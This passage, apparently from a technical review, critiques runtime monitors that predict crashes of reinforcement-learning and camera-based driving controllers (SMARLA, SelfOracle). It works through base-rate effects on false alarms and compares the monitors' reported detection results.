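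Kang and colleagues say the classifiers work across methods because the crashes share common patterns of behaviour. But a robot about to hit the ground probably looks much the same however the fall began. Because the recordings run up to the crash, the results show that a classifier can recognise the final moments of a fall, but not how early it could give a warning or whether anything could still prevent the fall.

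### When danger is rare

The share of crashes in the test data also makes a monitor look more useful than it would be in operation. Suppose a monitor is right 95 percent of the time on both dangerous and safe runs, and 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe runs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2 percent, are true. If 30 percent of runs were dangerous, as in the data that Kang and colleagues used, 89 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be true.

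If 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous, at least half of the monitor's alarms can be true only if it raises a false alarm in at most about 1 safe run in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a rate that low takes about 3,000 safe runs without an alarm.

A monitor also makes many predictions in each run. If it checks 12 separate stretches of a 300-step run, and each check has an independent 0.24 percent chance of a false alarm, about 2.8 percent of safe runs will have at least one false alarm.

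### Two earlier monitors

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, built a monitor for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Like their search method STARLA, the monitor relies on the controller's reward estimates for each action (Q-values), so an outside tester might not be able to use it.

SMARLA treats two situations as the same if their Q-values fall into the same intervals. In a three-lane motorway driving task, this reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136 groups. At each step, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, estimates the probability of a collision from the groups visited so far in the run. Disagreement between the trees gives a range around this estimate, and SMARLA raises an alarm when the top of the range passes 50 percent. Using the bottom of the range instead reduced false alarms on the motorway from 46 to 38 in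 1,000 runs.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco et al., 2019) introduces SelfOracle, a monitor for camera-based driving that needs no examples of failure. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs images, trained on images from normal driving. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the controller is receiving images unlike those it was trained on. SelfOracle averages the error over several images and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold, which the tester sets by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms in normal conditions.

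Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle with DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, the three steering networks from the model-car study, while changing the light and weather in a simulator. They counted a warning as successful only if it came more than 4 seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table compares both monitors, with SelfOracle at two settings:

| Monitor and task | Failures predicted | False alarms in safe cases | Alarms that were true | Warning |
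|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMARLA, Cart Pole | 99 of 99 | 1% of runs | 90% | 104 steps on average |
| SMARLA, MountainCar | 132 of 132 | 0.2% of runs | 99% | 74 steps on average |
| SMARLA, motorway | 40 of 59 | 5% of runs | 47% | 3 steps on average |
| SelfOracle, 5% setting | 405 of 526 | 12% of 3-second windows | 28% | over 4 seconds |
| SelfOracle, 1% setting | 294 of 526 | 5% of 3-second windows | 32% | over 4 seconds |

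SMARLA did much worse on the motorway than on the two simpler tasks. It missed almost a third of the collisions, and some of its alarms came only one step before impact. Zolfagharian and colleagues report a precision of about 97 percent for this task, but that figure averages over safe and unsafe predictions, and most runs were safe. Fewer than half of the alarms were correct, even though the car crashed in 5.9 percent of runs. If a controller crashed once in 1,000 runs, only about 1.4 percent of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. SMARLA also requires a fixed list of actions, such as "brake" or "move left", so it would need changes to monitor Roach's continuous steering.

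The table gives SelfOracle's false-alarm rates for drives with altered light or weather. In normal conditions, the rates were 4.6 percent at the 5 percent setting and 0.2 percent at the 1 percent setting. With 3-second windows, that is roughly one false alarm a minute at the 5 percent setting and one every 25 minutes at the 1 percent setting. Drivers would find the 1 percent setting far easier to tolerate, but it misses 44 percent of the failures. (The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for the setting that predicted 77 percent of failures, but the detailed results give 4.6 percent.)

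The predictions were almost as good 6 seconds before a failure as closer to it. Stocco and Calzana warn that this may be due to their tracks, where unusual light or weather was almost always present. SelfOracle may therefore have been detecting rain or darkness instead of an approaching crash. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) makes the main criticism of SelfOracle, which is that it has no information about the controller's internal workings. Its only link to the controller is their shared training images. If a controller steers badly on a familiar sunny road, SelfOracle is unlikely to raise an alarm. The alternatives in that study, ThirdEye and measures of the network's uncertainty, use information from inside the controller.

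Retraining a controller can also make its monitor out of date. SMARLA's classifier learned which patterns of Q-values came before a collision, and a retrained controller may produce different patterns. The tester then needs new examples of failure, which become harder to collect as the controller improves. SMARLA's motorway classifier learned from 222 collisions in 4,000 random runs, but a much safer controller would collide so rarely in random runs that the tester would have to use a search to find most of the examples.

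None of these studies let an alarm change what the controller did. Zolfagharian and colleagues let each run finish, and Stocco and Calzana analysed recorded images. The results therefore show how well the monitors predicted failures, but not how many crashes they would have prevented. Braking suddenly after a false alarm could cause a crash if another car is close behind. Once a monitor can brake or take over the steering, it becomes part of the system under test, so the tester has to run the controller, the monitor and the emergency response together in closed loop.
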